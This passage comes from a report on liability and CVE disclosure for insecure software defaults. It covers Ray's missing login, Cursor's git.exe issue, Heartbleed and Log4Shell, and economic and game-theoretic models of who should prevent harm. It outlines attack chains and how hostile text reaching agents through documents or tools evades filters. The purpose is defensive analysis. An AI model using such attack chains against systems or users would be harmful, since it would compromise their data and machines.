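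The supplier has the first say if it is a CNA. When a problem is already public and the supplier declines to assign a number or does not answer within 72 hours, a Root (an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs) must decide whether there is a vulnerability. If the Root finds one, it must have another CNA assign the number. When the problem is not yet public and the supplier sees no vulnerability, the researcher has to open a dispute.

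According to minutes of the CVE Board (2026), the program's governing body, the 72 hours are meant to begin only after somebody has determined that a vulnerability exists. That determination is the point in dispute, so the process can take longer than 72 hours. The same minutes describe a dispute in which a vendor saw no vulnerability in a report. Another CNA took up the researcher's case with MITRE, the US non-profit that administers the catalogue, and eventually published the record.

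If the supplier is not a CNA, the researcher can apply to MITRE. MITRE (2026) accepts such requests even when the supplier is unwilling, provided the claim is valid under the rules. It also accepts requests refused by suppliers that assign numbers only above a certain level of risk. These requests wait in the same queue as all others, and MITRE describes 2026 as a year of "substantial challenges", largely because of AI.

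Until August 2026, the rule on defaults was a single sentence recommending that CNAs treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. In a public discussion, CVE Program participants objected that "insecure" was subjective, and that suppliers might make worse design choices just to avoid a CVE number. They kept returning to an "element of surprise": a well-known, clearly documented default is less of a vulnerability than one that catches its users out. The current rule keeps the old recommendation and adds more specific guidance:

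- CNAs should count a default as a vulnerability if it is poorly documented or leads to surprising security behaviour.
- They should also do so if the default allows direct exploitation.
- They may decide that a consistently well-documented and widely known default is not a vulnerability.
- They should not count a well-documented change that an authorised user makes away from the default.
- If a supplier changes a default to address a vulnerability, they should agree that there was one.

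The final text allows CNAs not to count well-known open defaults as vulnerabilities, whereas an earlier draft recommended this. A CNA can therefore still record such a default. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision should assign a CVE number. CNAs must not decide solely on the type of technology, so a supplier cannot get an exemption merely because its product is AI.

Anyone who disagrees with a record can dispute it. The CNA may then withdraw the record, or keep it with a "disputed" tag and an explanation. In *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), the security company runZero counted 120 disputed records among the 40,480 with a 2025 number. Only 18 others had been withdrawn after a dispute. Disputes are rare, but these counts leave out reports that never became records because the vendor closed them and the researcher gave up, and such refusals may not be rare.

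### Ray's missing login

Ray is an open-source framework, made by the company Anyscale, that runs large computing jobs, such as training an AI model, across a cluster of machines. Users submit programs for Ray to run. In 2023 Ray did not require users to log in, so anyone who could reach the submission interface over a network could run code on the cluster. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* credits researchers at the security firm Bishop Fox with discovering this that August.

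Ray's missing login was one of five reported flaws. According to TechTarget, Anyscale fixed the other four and called this one a feature. Plushcap's summary says Anyscale left out the login by design because Ray's security boundary lay outside the cluster, so the owner was supposed to keep strangers off the network. Anyscale did see some value in a login as an extra layer of protection and planned to add one.

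MITRE gave Ray's missing login a CVE number anyway and published the record in November 2023. *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), is tagged "disputed" and includes Anyscale's view that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray is only for strictly controlled networks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated the severity at 9.8 out of 10.

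Ray's users therefore got a CVE record for the root cause, while MCP's users did not. But the record was a weak alert, because CISA's list of affected versions in MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) includes only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 and leaves the status of all others unknown. A scanner that follows the list strictly would report nothing for a later version with the same open interface.

Attackers had been using the interface since September 2023, according to Wiz. In 2024 the security firm Oligo reported widespread attacks, which it named ShadowRay. A later campaign turned hijacked clusters into a self-spreading botnet. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* puts the number of exposed Ray servers at more than 230,000. Attackers could have reached all of these, but how many they took over in either campaign is uncertain. As with Power Apps, written instructions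 were not enough, since every owner of an exposed server had ignored or missed Anyscale's.

Other companies supplied some of the missing protection. Red Hat, which offers Ray as part of its OpenShift AI platform, noted that Ray's documentation makes developers or platform providers responsible for their own security. Red Hat added network isolation and login controls around Ray clusters by default.

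Ray 2.52.0 introduced a login based on a token, a secret shared by the machines in a cluster, but left it off by default. On 26 November 2025 VulnCheck, a security firm that is also a CNA, assigned a second CVE number, CVE-2025-34351, to that default and rated it 9.3. Six days later it withdrew the number at MITRE's request because, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the assignment "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". A later edit added that the assignment conflicted with the existing number.

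Having two numbers for one problem is confusing, and that conflict alone might have justified the withdrawal. But MITRE's first stated reason was the vendor's own account of how people should use the product. The program's rules at the time still recommended treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, so the vendor's intent carried more weight than the rules suggest it should. Databases also handled the withdrawal differently. GitLab's advisory database has an entry for the withdrawn number and offers to detect the problem with GitLab's scanner.

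Anyscale has since changed the default. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on for local clusters, though one way of starting a cluster gives only a warning if no token exists. Version 2.61 extends the login to all clusters. Owners who don't want it must then switch it off on every machine, and they get a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it. Older clusters stay open until their owners upgrade or turn the login on.

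The 2023 CVE record remains disputed. Anyscale reversed the design decision without accepting that it had been a vulnerability. The current CVE rules give vendors some reason to do this, because a vendor that describes a safer default as a new feature avoids the recommendation that CNAs treat the old default as a vulnerability.

### The vendors' case and the researchers' reply

Some products, such as Python interpreters, command shells and Ray clusters, exist to run the code people give them, so a researcher can always show that they do. If each had a CVE number for this, scanners would show alerts that nobody could clear, and users would learn to ignore other alerts too. The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, an older guide, acknowledges that one person's vulnerability can be "another person's intended functionality".

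Vendors and volunteer maintainers also have too many reports to read. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) recalls that the curl project cancelled its bug bounty because of worthless AI-generated submissions. He quotes a Red Hat engineer who saw several groups using language models report the same flaw while it was still confidential. Bachmeyer believes most maintainers have stopped replying to invalid AI reports. Calling a behaviour intended gives people with hundreds of reports to read a quick way to close the bad ones.

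The flood of reports explains why vendors' replies are short, but it doesn't show that the replies are correct. If twenty people report the same default, the vendor can answer the design question for all of them with one published explanation. Bachmeyer thinks duplicate reports are a reason to fix a flaw faster, because attackers can find it with the same tools the reporters used.

The point about code-running tools is stronger, but it does not cover every product that runs code. In December 2025 Mindgard reported that Cursor runs a malicious program named git.exe when a user opens a project folder containing it. HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, confirmed the report. More than six months and nearly two hundred releases later, Cursor had not fixed the problem. After Mindgard published the details, Cursor said the report was outside both its bounty programme and its definition of a security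 issue, because customers are responsible for judging the folders they open. It admitted that it should have told Mindgard sooner.

Mindgard, a party to this dispute, argues that a vendor may choose which reports it pays for, but customers need the fix either way. It adds that customers can share responsibility only for decisions they can see, and Cursor shows no prompt before the program runs. Several other tools, including GitPython and Git LFS, have fixed variations of the same weakness, and Mindgard says the industry has consistently assigned CVE numbers to such flaws.

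The CVE Program's idea of surprise separates these cases fairly well. Users expect a Python interpreter to run Python, but a developer who opens a folder to read it does not expect to start a program. It is harder to decide whose surprise matters. The MCP launch does not surprise the protocol's maintainers, but it apparently surprised some of the developers who built on it. Under the rules, CNAs should consider documentation, general knowledge and common uses, which points towards judging by ordinary users' expectations, with a vendor's statement of intent as only part of the evidence.

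### The result in the sample case

In the sample case, the researcher can publish the problem and request a CVE number for A's toolkit, whatever A says. The arguments for assigning one are that integrators probably don't expect the open field, and that A documented the danger only after the report, so the default was not consistently well documented. The arguments against are that the toolkit alone doesn't give an outsider access, and that an integrator can use it safely by keeping the field off the web. Under Rule 4.2.14, B's booking assistant should then get the number instead. I expect a CNA would decide that way, though a Root could reasonably disagree.

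However, B's assistant can get a number only after somebody notices B's web page, and the attacker noticed it first. B's scanner had nothing to report for six months. If the toolkit had been given a number, even a disputed one, the scanner could have alerted B during that time, and B could have removed the field without waiting for A to change anything. It is uncertain whether B would have acted on an alert that offered no corrected version.

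Assigning the assistant a CVE number after the attack would warn B's other clinics. It would not require A to change its default or B to fix its page, because the CVE rules bind only the organisations that assign the numbers. The rules also give the patients no claim to any of the 400,000 euros.

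## What happened to the makers and users of OpenSSL and Log4j

In the sample case, provider A keeps its default and releases no corrected version. By contrast, the developers of two free software components, OpenSSL and Log4j, released fixes within about a day of serious flaws becoming public. OpenSSL's fix for Heartbleed came in April 2014 and Log4j's fix for Log4Shell in December 2021. Users still needed years to fix their own systems, and the legal consequences fell on them rather than on the developers.

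### A bug in OpenSSL and a feature in Log4j

Programs use OpenSSL to encrypt traffic, for example between a browser and a bank's website. In 2012 its developers released a version with a heartbeat feature, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short text and states its length, and the other sends the same text back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the real one. An attacker could send a single character, claim that it was about 64,000 characters long, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory. That memory could include passwords or the private key the site uses to prove its identity.

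Heartbleed was an ordinary implementation bug, and nobody called it intended. But a default made it much worse, because the standard build of OpenSSL included heartbeat whether or not a website needed it. According to Netcraft, an internet monitoring company, site owners who could not upgrade at once could rebuild OpenSSL without heartbeat. Halderman, Bailey and colleagues estimated that attackers could read memory from 24–55% of popular sites that used encryption. If heartbeat had been off by default, the bug would have exposed only the sites whose owners had turned it on.

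Java programs use Log4j to keep a log, a running record of events such as logins and errors. If the text being logged contains a special expression called a lookup, Log4j replaces the expression with a value, such as the version of Java on the machine.

In July 2013 Ko asked the Log4j maintainers, in *JNDI Lookup plugin support*, to add a lookup that used JNDI, a Java service that finds resources by name, including on other computers. Ko filed this as a new feature, attached the finished code and wrote that it would be "really convenient" in configuration files. The maintainers accepted it on 18 July, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an inquiry by US officials and industry experts.

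Administrators write configuration files, so a lookup there is fairly safe. By default, however, Log4j also carried out lookups inside log messages, which often contain text that strangers have typed. An attack took four steps:

1. The attacker typed a JNDI lookup containing the address of their own server into something the program would log, such as a username field or a Minecraft chat.
2. The program passed the text to Log4j.
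3. Log4j recognised the lookup and contacted the attacker's server.
4. The server replied with code, and the program ran it.

Every part of this worked as its author intended, but nobody had intended strangers to use the parts together. The Cyber Safety Review Board calls the result "unintended functionality". Log4Shell is therefore closer to the older definition of a flaw, an oversight in design, than to a default that a vendor has considered and decided to keep. The maintainers never defended the behaviour as expected. They published a CVE record, and the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

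The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a reviewer with the right experience could have found the Log4j problem in 2013, but that its volunteer maintainers had no resources for such a review. At a security conference in 2016, researchers showed how attackers could use JNDI lookups to run code, and others published related work in 2017 and 2019.

Christian Grobmeier, one of the Log4j maintainers, said in The Record's *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process* that better funding would not necessarily have caught the flaw. He later told GitHub, for *Inside the breach that broke the internet*, that security training five years earlier might have prevented it. GitHub runs the training programme he was praising, but the two remarks are compatible, because the team needed someone who knew what JNDI could do, and more hours of ordinary programming would not have provided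 that knowledge.

### From an off switch to removal

An engineer at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. The maintainers were still preparing a release on 9 December when the engineer warned them that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. They brought the release forward to the next day. It did not end the problem, and three more releases followed by the end of the month. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities* lists what each one changed:

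| Release | Flaw published | What the maintainers changed | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 10 December | Turned off lookups in messages by default and tried to limit JNDI to the same machine | Strangers' text could still trigger a lookup in some configurations |
| 2.16.0 | 14 December | Removed lookups in messages and turned off JNDI by default | Strangers' text could crash a program in some configurations |
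| 2.17.0 | 18 December | Stopped endless nested lookups and removed LDAP, the network protocol used in the original attack | Someone able to edit the configuration could run code through a database connection |
| 2.17.1 | 28 December | Limited that connection to local Java resources and required users to turn JNDI on for it | Nothing further that month |

The maintainers moved from a safer default to removing message lookups in about four days. With the 2.16.0 release, the Apache Software Foundation announced that this removal was recommended but not strictly necessary to fix Log4Shell. The foundation also turned off JNDI because leaving it on "introduces an undue risk for our users". Anyone who still needed JNDI had to set an option to "true".

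The maintainers first rated the severity of the flaw in Log4j 2.15.0 at 3.7 out of 10 because they expected it to cause a crash at worst. Other researchers then found ways to run code through it, and the maintainers raised the score to 9.0.

Advice about settings protected users less well than the new releases did. The maintainers' first public notice, *CVE-2021-44228* (Goers, 2021), told users of many older versions that they could protect themselves by switching on an option that disabled message lookups. The team later withdrew this advice because it found other code paths that still performed lookups. Users who had followed it exactly were still exposed, and those who did not check again may never have found out.

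According to the developer site SegmentFault, the maintainer Volkan Yazıcı wrote on 11 December that the team disliked the feature but had kept it for users who depended on it. Within days the team removed it anyway. This was easier because most users probably did not need JNDI, as the maintainers said when they turned it off in the release covered by The Register's *Apache takes off, nukes insecure feature at the heart of Log4j* (2021).

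### Who did the work and who paid

In June 2014, more than two months after OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed, about 309,000 public web servers were still vulnerable because their operators had not installed the fix. A search in July 2017 found 144,000 vulnerable devices. Site owners who installed the fix also had to replace the certificates tied to their private keys, because an attacker might already have copied those keys. Three weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, more than 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced.

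Heartbleed also led to a breach much like the one in the sample case. About a week after the flaw became public, attackers used it to steal security keys from Community Health Systems, a large US hospital chain, and copied 4.5 million patients' records. In 2020 the group settled with the US health department for $2.3 million and with 28 states for $5 million, while OpenSSL's developers paid nothing.

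OpenSSL's makers would have had little money to pay damages. At the time of Heartbleed, the foundation behind OpenSSL received about 2,000 dollars a year in donations, earned some more from support contracts, and had one full-time developer. Weeks later, the Linux Foundation started a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative, and about a dozen large technology companies each pledged it at least 100,000 dollars a year for three years. OpenSSL was among the first projects to benefit. No law required these companies to contribute, and they had built products on the library for years before Heartbleed showed them that they depended on it and they began to fund it.

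The fund did not prevent a repeat. When Log4Shell became public seven years later, nearly 7,000 other open-source projects depended on Log4j, but it had "nobody paid to maintain it", according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. Volunteers wrote the fixes around their day jobs, and Grobmeier told GitHub that some of them stopped sleeping.

Log4j's users often had more trouble finding the component than replacing it. Other software packages contained it, sometimes several layers down, and the project had no list of its users. Some companies keep a software bill of materials, which lists the components in each product, but none of the representatives the Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed about these lists reported finding a vulnerable copy of Log4j with one.

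One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j vulnerability on its own networks, roughly a year of full-time work for sixteen people. The Cyber Safety Review Board gives no total for the economy, but it reports that the work delayed other tasks, including responses to other vulnerabilities, and contributed to burnout among security staff.

Attacks did less damage than many experts had predicted. By July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, though it could have missed some because many organisations did not record such attacks and few had to report them. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Log4Shell's largest documented cost was the clean-up, which fell on organisations that had never chosen JNDI and often did not know they had Log4j.

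### Why the users faced the law and the volunteers did not

The licences for OpenSSL and Log4j let anyone use the software for free, but they provide it "as is", without any warranty, and disclaim the makers' liability for damage as far as the law allows. The makers also had no contracts with the companies using their code, so a hospital chain, for example, had no promise to enforce. Nor did the makers hold any of those companies' customer data.

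A licence does not bind a patient who never accepted it, so in principle the patient could sue a volunteer for negligence. To win, the patient would have to persuade a court that an unpaid programmer owed a duty of care to the customers of every company that might download the code. No court appears to have found such a duty, and EU product law now exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

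Unlike the makers of the code, the companies using it had collected people's data for their own business. In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned them to update Log4j. The FTC (2022) argued that several laws create a duty to take reasonable steps against known vulnerabilities, including the FTC Act, which generally bans unfair and deceptive business practices. It said it would use its "full legal authority" against companies that failed to protect consumer data from Log4j "or similar known vulnerabilities in the future". A company could break the law just by failing to identify a vulnerable copy.

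The warning contains no comparable threat against Log4j's maintainers. It describes such projects as often run by volunteers without enough people or money, a wider problem for the agency to consider. The FTC Act would also have been poorly suited to action against them, since it mainly covers for-profit businesses.

To show that it was serious, the FTC pointed to Equifax, which collects consumers' credit information. Equifax used Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications. In March 2017 the project released a fix for a serious flaw, and Equifax's security team told staff to install it within 48 hours. Nobody checked that they had done so on the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit reports. Attackers entered through that site in May, and the breach exposed the personal information of 147 million people. Equifax settled with the FTC, the Consumer Financial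 Protection Bureau and the states for at least $575 million and up to $700 million.

The flaw was in Struts, but Equifax paid because it knew about the flaw and did not install the free patch. It settled, so no court ruled on whether this made it liable. Even so, the Cyber Safety Review Board heard anecdotal reports that the FTC's warning of legal action prompted many companies to deal with Log4j, when technical advice alone apparently had not.

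### How far the comparison with a provider holds

Log4j resembles provider A's toolkit more closely than OpenSSL does. OpenSSL's developers forgot a check they would obviously have wanted, whereas Log4j's feature worked as designed, as A's launch field does. But the resemblance is weaker in how the attacker's text gets in. Log4Shell attacks arrived in log messages, and a logging library is expected to handle text from strangers. In the sample case, the command arrives through a settings field that firm B chose to put on a public page.

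Log4j's own maintainers treat this difference as decisive. Their current policy, the Apache Software Foundation's *Security*, divides the inputs according to who controls them:

- Log messages may contain anything, and the project must handle hostile text in them safely.
- Developers control certain parts of the code, such as the names of loggers, and must not fill these with users' text.
- Administrators control the configuration and must keep outsiders away from it.

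The Log4j team rejects reports that assume an attacker can edit the configuration. It has applied this rule retroactively to a flaw in log4net, a sister project. The flaw still has a CVE number and a severity score of 9.8, but under the team's policy it is no longer considered a vulnerability because the attack requires a hostile configuration file. By this reasoning, the maintainers would probably side with Anthropic on the MCP launch field, even after their experience with Log4Shell.

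They would be less likely to approve of how integrators found out. Karwasz, in *Lessons from Log4Shell*, admits that before 2021 much of the project's security knowledge was only in a few maintainers' heads. The team rewrote the documentation and published the division of duties above, which it must revise whenever a security-relevant default changes or a report does not fit the categories. Provider A, by contrast, added its caution only after a researcher had complained, and the MCP project also amended its policy after OX's report. A maker can reasonably leave its users to handle a danger, but they need to know about it before they build.

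A foundation model provider cannot use the part of the volunteers' defence that rests on their lack of resources. Log4j's maintainers gained nothing when another company adopted the library, and in 2013 they could not afford an expert review. A provider employs security specialists, and its free toolkit brings it business because integrators who use the toolkit will often pay for the model as well. Transferring the toolkit to a non-profit foundation, as happened with MCP, complicates this, but the provider's engineers are still paid.

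More money would not solve all of the volunteers' problems. Log4j has since received outside funding, including from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for a bug bounty. The programme has brought in 140 reports since July 2024 for Log4j and its two sister projects, and ten of them led to CVE numbers. But Karwasz writes that two active maintainers still do most of the work on Log4j. GitHub reports that when somebody offered the team money, many members declined because of taxes or existing jobs. A small toolkit that a provider's staff maintain on the side could be just as understaffed, though the provider could assign more people to it.

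A provider may also control the service, as Google did with its API keys, but that does not help with a toolkit. An altered MCP toolkit would spread as slowly as a new version of Log4j, and old copies would remain for years, so Log4j is a good guide to what happens when a provider delays a change. While the default stays open, integrators who adopt it add more copies each month that somebody will later have to find.

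The provider can tell at least some of its toolkit's users about the risk. Apache's volunteers did not know who used Log4j, so they could not email them, and firms learned of Log4Shell from Twitter. Provider A does not know everyone who downloads its toolkit either, but it has B's contact details because B also pays for its hosted model. A could have reached B by emailing all its customers during the six months before the attack, though B might not have read the email.

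The lesson about workarounds also applies despite the differences in money and control. Log4j's maintainers knew their code better than anyone, yet the setting they first recommended still left some routes open to attackers. An integrator who receives a general caution has to find every such route without that knowledge. Flowise was in roughly that position when OX got past its list of approved programs.

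Log4j could remove message lookups because few people needed them, but MCP's STDIO transport exists to start local programs. The better model for MCP is Log4j 2.16.0's change to JNDI, which disabled it by default but let users turn it back on. This is similar to the "dangerous mode" flag that OX proposed and Anthropic declined. Log4j shows that maintainers can add such a flag quickly if they want to, though the experience of two unpaid or barely paid projects doesn't prove that it would work for MCP.

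The legal lesson applies only in part here. If firm B also sold its assistant to American clinics, the FTC would have good reason to look at B, which handles patients' data, and the fact that A wrote the toolkit would not excuse B. But Equifax and the companies using Log4j had a published vulnerability and a fix to install. B had neither, because A had called the behaviour intended. An agency would have to rely on A's caution in the documentation, or argue that letting strangers choose which program a server starts is careless even without a published warning. The second argument seems strong here, but it would be much weaker against an integrator whose mistake was harder to see, such as a Google customer who had followed Google's own instructions.

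## Who can prevent the harm at least cost

In the sample case, either firm B or provider A could have prevented the attack. Economists who study law ask which party could have prevented it at lower cost. For a risky default, the answer depends mainly on how many integrators use the tool and how many of them know about the danger.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The cost of accidents includes both the damage and the precautions people take against it. Law and economics looks for rules that keep the total low. Around 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the loss should often fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident for the least money. That party then has a reason to act whenever prevention costs less than the damage. If a guard costing 10 euros prevents the same injuries as a training course costing 200 euros, the maker of the machine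 should pay for the injuries, even though its customers could have taken the course.

The best-known economic test for carelessness comes from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, in which the American judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss. Under this test, anyone who skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss is careless. But two parties can both be careless about the same accident, and Hand's formula gives no way to choose between them.

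Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that courts ask which party was in the better position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. The court would not have to make that comparison itself. Under this test, a party that could have prevented the accident at low cost but had no way of knowing about the danger was not in a good position to decide.

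Calabresi's idea works best when one party's precaution is enough, but the risk often depends on both sides, as with a driver and a pedestrian. The economist Steven Shavell analysed such accidents in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). If drivers must pay for every accident however careful they were, pedestrians have no financial reason to look before crossing. If drivers pay only when they were careless, they drive carefully to avoid paying. Pedestrians then bear the remaining losses, so they take care too.

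Under the second rule, careful drivers pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they drive more than they would if they had to pay for those losses. A provider that met a standard of care would likewise have no reason to limit how widely it gave away a risky toolkit.

Shavell's pedestrian is both the victim and a party who can take care. With a toolkit, the integrator can take care, but the patients suffer much of the loss. Making the integrator responsible for its own precautions therefore works only if the integrator also expects to pay when those precautions fail.

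### A worked comparison

Suppose N integrators use A's toolkit. If A fixes the default in the toolkit, it spends F on writing, testing and documenting the change, and each integrator spends b on adapting its product. The total cost is F + N·b.

If the problem is fixed downstream, each integrator spends c protecting its own product. Some protections will fail, as Flowise's filter did. If q is the chance that a protection fails, p the chance of an attack and L the loss from a successful one, each integrator still faces an expected loss of q·p·L. Across N integrators, the total cost is N·(c + q·p·L).

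Let F be 50,000 euros, b 300, c 2,000 and L 400,000, with q at 0.1 and p at 0.02. L is the loss in the sample case, and the other values are illustrative. The downstream fix leaves an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.02 × 400,000 = 800 euros, so it costs 2,800 euros per integrator. Fixing the toolkit upstream costs 50,000 euros once plus 300 euros per integrator. Before the one-time payment, the upstream fix saves 2,500 euros per integrator, so the two totals are equal at 50,000 / 2,500 = 20 integrators.

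With 5 integrators, the downstream fix costs 14,000 euros and the upstream fix 51,500. With 1,000 integrators, the downstream fix costs 2.8 million euros and the upstream fix 350,000. At that size A's own cost, F, hardly matters, because it could rise to 2.5 million euros before the downstream fix became cheaper. A dispute about a widely used toolkit should therefore focus on the costs per integrator, which depend on how much a change would disrupt their products and how well they can protect themselves without it.

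### When the result changes

The comparison so far assumes that every integrator knows about the danger and acts on it, and that the upstream fix always works. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the other amounts the same.

| Changed assumption | Upstream fix is cheaper from |
|---|---|
| None | 21 integrators |
| Half of the integrators never learn of the danger and do nothing | 10 integrators |
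| The upstream fix misses one attack in ten | 30 integrators |
| The upstream fix misses one attack in three | Never |
| A quarter need the old behaviour and must rebuild their products for 12,000 euros each | Never |
| A quarter need the old behaviour and can switch it back on | 28 integrators |
| Only one in twenty lets strangers reach the field, and each can check this for 100 euros | Never |

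An integrator that does nothing faces an expected loss of 0.02 × 400,000 = 8,000 euros, almost three times the cost of protecting itself. The provider therefore has a strong reason to act when integrators don't know they are exposed, as many Log4j users didn't.

The upstream fix loses its advantage if it lets through more than about 31% of attacks, even with a million integrators. OX Security used the program npx to get past Flowise's filter, so a toolkit that approved npx might well let through more than that. Measuring real changes to defaults is a better way to estimate this share than assuming a figure.

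The two rows about integrators who need the old behaviour show why the form of the change matters. A ban would force these integrators, a quarter of the total, to rebuild. That raises the average disruption to 3,225 euros per integrator, more than the 2,800 it would cost each to protect itself. If the toolkit has a switch, the same quarter spend 300 euros each to turn the old behaviour back on and 2,800 on their own protection, while the other three quarters become safe by default. The upstream fix would then stop being worthwhile only if about nine in ten integrators used the switch. The "dangerous mode" flag that OX proposed for MCP is a switch of this kind.

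The last row is the best economic case for Anthropic's position. An MCP developer who writes the launch entry on a laptop has nothing to fix, and only the developer knows whether anyone else can reach that entry. If every integrator could easily check who can reach the entry, the average downstream cost would be only 240 euros, less than the cost of the disruption from changing the toolkit. The weak point is the 100-euro check, which developers can make only if they know there is something to check.

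### Evidence on who can act

For hosted models, which the provider runs on its own computers, researchers have counted the defences that each side can put in place. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 50 published defences. Customers can deploy 20 of them without the provider's cooperation, and the other 30 need the provider. Grouped by type, the review's results look like this:

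| Type of defence | Customer can deploy alone | Needs the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or disguising sensitive text before sending it | 5 | 0 |
| Filters and checks on what enters and leaves the model | 7 | 1 |
| Separating untrusted text from the power to act | 4 | 0 |
| Training or adjusting the model to resist attacks | 1 | 7 |
| Adding random noise to protect private examples | 2 | 3 |
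| Checking which model the provider really runs | 1 | 3 |
| Encrypted computation and protected hardware | 0 | 10 |
| Separating customers who share the same servers | 0 | 2 |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | 0 | 4 |

Across all the defences counted, the provider is better placed to act, but the customer is better placed for the types that matter most for tools and agents. Ten of the defences address hostile text that reaches a model through web pages, documents or tools, and customers can deploy seven of those without the provider's help. One of them, CaMeL, writes its plan from the user's request only, so text it reads later cannot change which tools it calls. A firm in B's position can add this kind of defence around a model it doesn't control, though it gives up tasks in which the next step depends on what the model reads.

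Filters are easier to add but less reliable. Zhou and colleagues cite a test in which attackers who adapted to each defence got past all twelve, most of them more than 90% of the time. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, writes that nobody yet knows how to secure AI agents completely, and that the best current practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. An integrator therefore needs safeguards of its own even if the provider trains its model well. But a toolkit's launch function is ordinary software, so its maintainers can make it refuse a program much more reliably than they can make a model refuse an instruction.

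The count of 20 and 30 needs some caution because it covers published research, not what companies use, and gives minor techniques the same weight as important ones. The review's two coders also agreed less often about who could deploy a defence than about most other questions. And a party that can act may not be able to do so at low cost. B could rewrite A's open-source toolkit, but every other integrator would have to do the same.

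### Whom the experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists on who should deal with AI risks. They rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor for 24 risks, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

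Experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and rated governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly. They mostly gave people affected by AI decisions a 2 or 3, although they judged these people and AI users to be the most vulnerable. Deployers fell in between, with moderate to high responsibility for many risks. One participant rated developers highest because they decide "critical parameters (such as default setting)".

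Other participants argued that the deployer should be responsible. The survey counts any organisation that puts AI into a product for customers as a deployer, so the term covers firm B as well as the clinic. On leaks of private data, one expert wrote that "responsibility should track control over exposure and privity with the data subject" (privity is a direct legal relationship). The deployer chooses the suppliers, decides what data to send and how long to keep it, and makes the promises to users. Another participant called it "wrong-headed" to make model developers responsible for security flaws, since no system can be expected to secure itself.

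These are good arguments about B's web page, which A never saw. They are weaker as a defence of A's toolkit, because the deployers' advocate, who made the case about private data, also wrote that model and infrastructure providers "must supply safe defaults".

The ratings are weak evidence about cost, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and did not ask which precautions would work or what they would cost. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and some had nominated themselves, so they may worry more about it than other experts. They also rated broad risks such as "AI system security vulnerabilities", which include much more than a toolkit's settings.

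*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, comes closer to a working rule. It advises organisations to take on a safety task if they have enough information and ability to act usefully, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. Like Hirschoff and Calabresi's test, this rule depends on knowledge as well as cost, but it can give the same task to two organisations, which suits accidents that both should guard against.

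### What providers do when only integrators face a rule

Whoever could act most cheaply will not necessarily do so, and a rule aimed at one party can change what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this with a game between a regulator, a provider and a specialist that adapts the provider's model for a particular use. The order of moves is:

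1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the provider, the specialist or both.
2. The provider and the specialist agree how to share the revenue.
3. The provider brings the technology to some level of safety and pays for it.
4. The specialist raises the safety further, or leaves it alone, and pays for any increase.
5. The two share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety.

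Either company can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, the cost of each company's contribution is its square, and revenue equals the final safety level. The results below follow from these rules if the companies split the revenue equally:

| Rule | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
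| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the provider contributes 0.25 to safety because the specialist will add only another 0.25 whatever the provider does. Requiring the specialist to ensure a total of at least 0.49, just below the current 0.5, removes the provider's reason to contribute. The provider knows that the specialist must now reach 0.49 alone if necessary, and that doing so still leaves the specialist a tiny profit. The provider therefore contributes nothing and collects half the revenue. Safety falls slightly, and the specialist loses almost all of its profit.

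With these amounts, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot lower it, which is why Laufer and colleagues speak of weak regulation. They prove that in every game of this simple type where both companies receive part of the revenue, some weak minimum for the specialist alone lowers safety. In one example with three specialists and performance as a second quality, a minimum for the specialists alone made the product less safe in two of the three fields.

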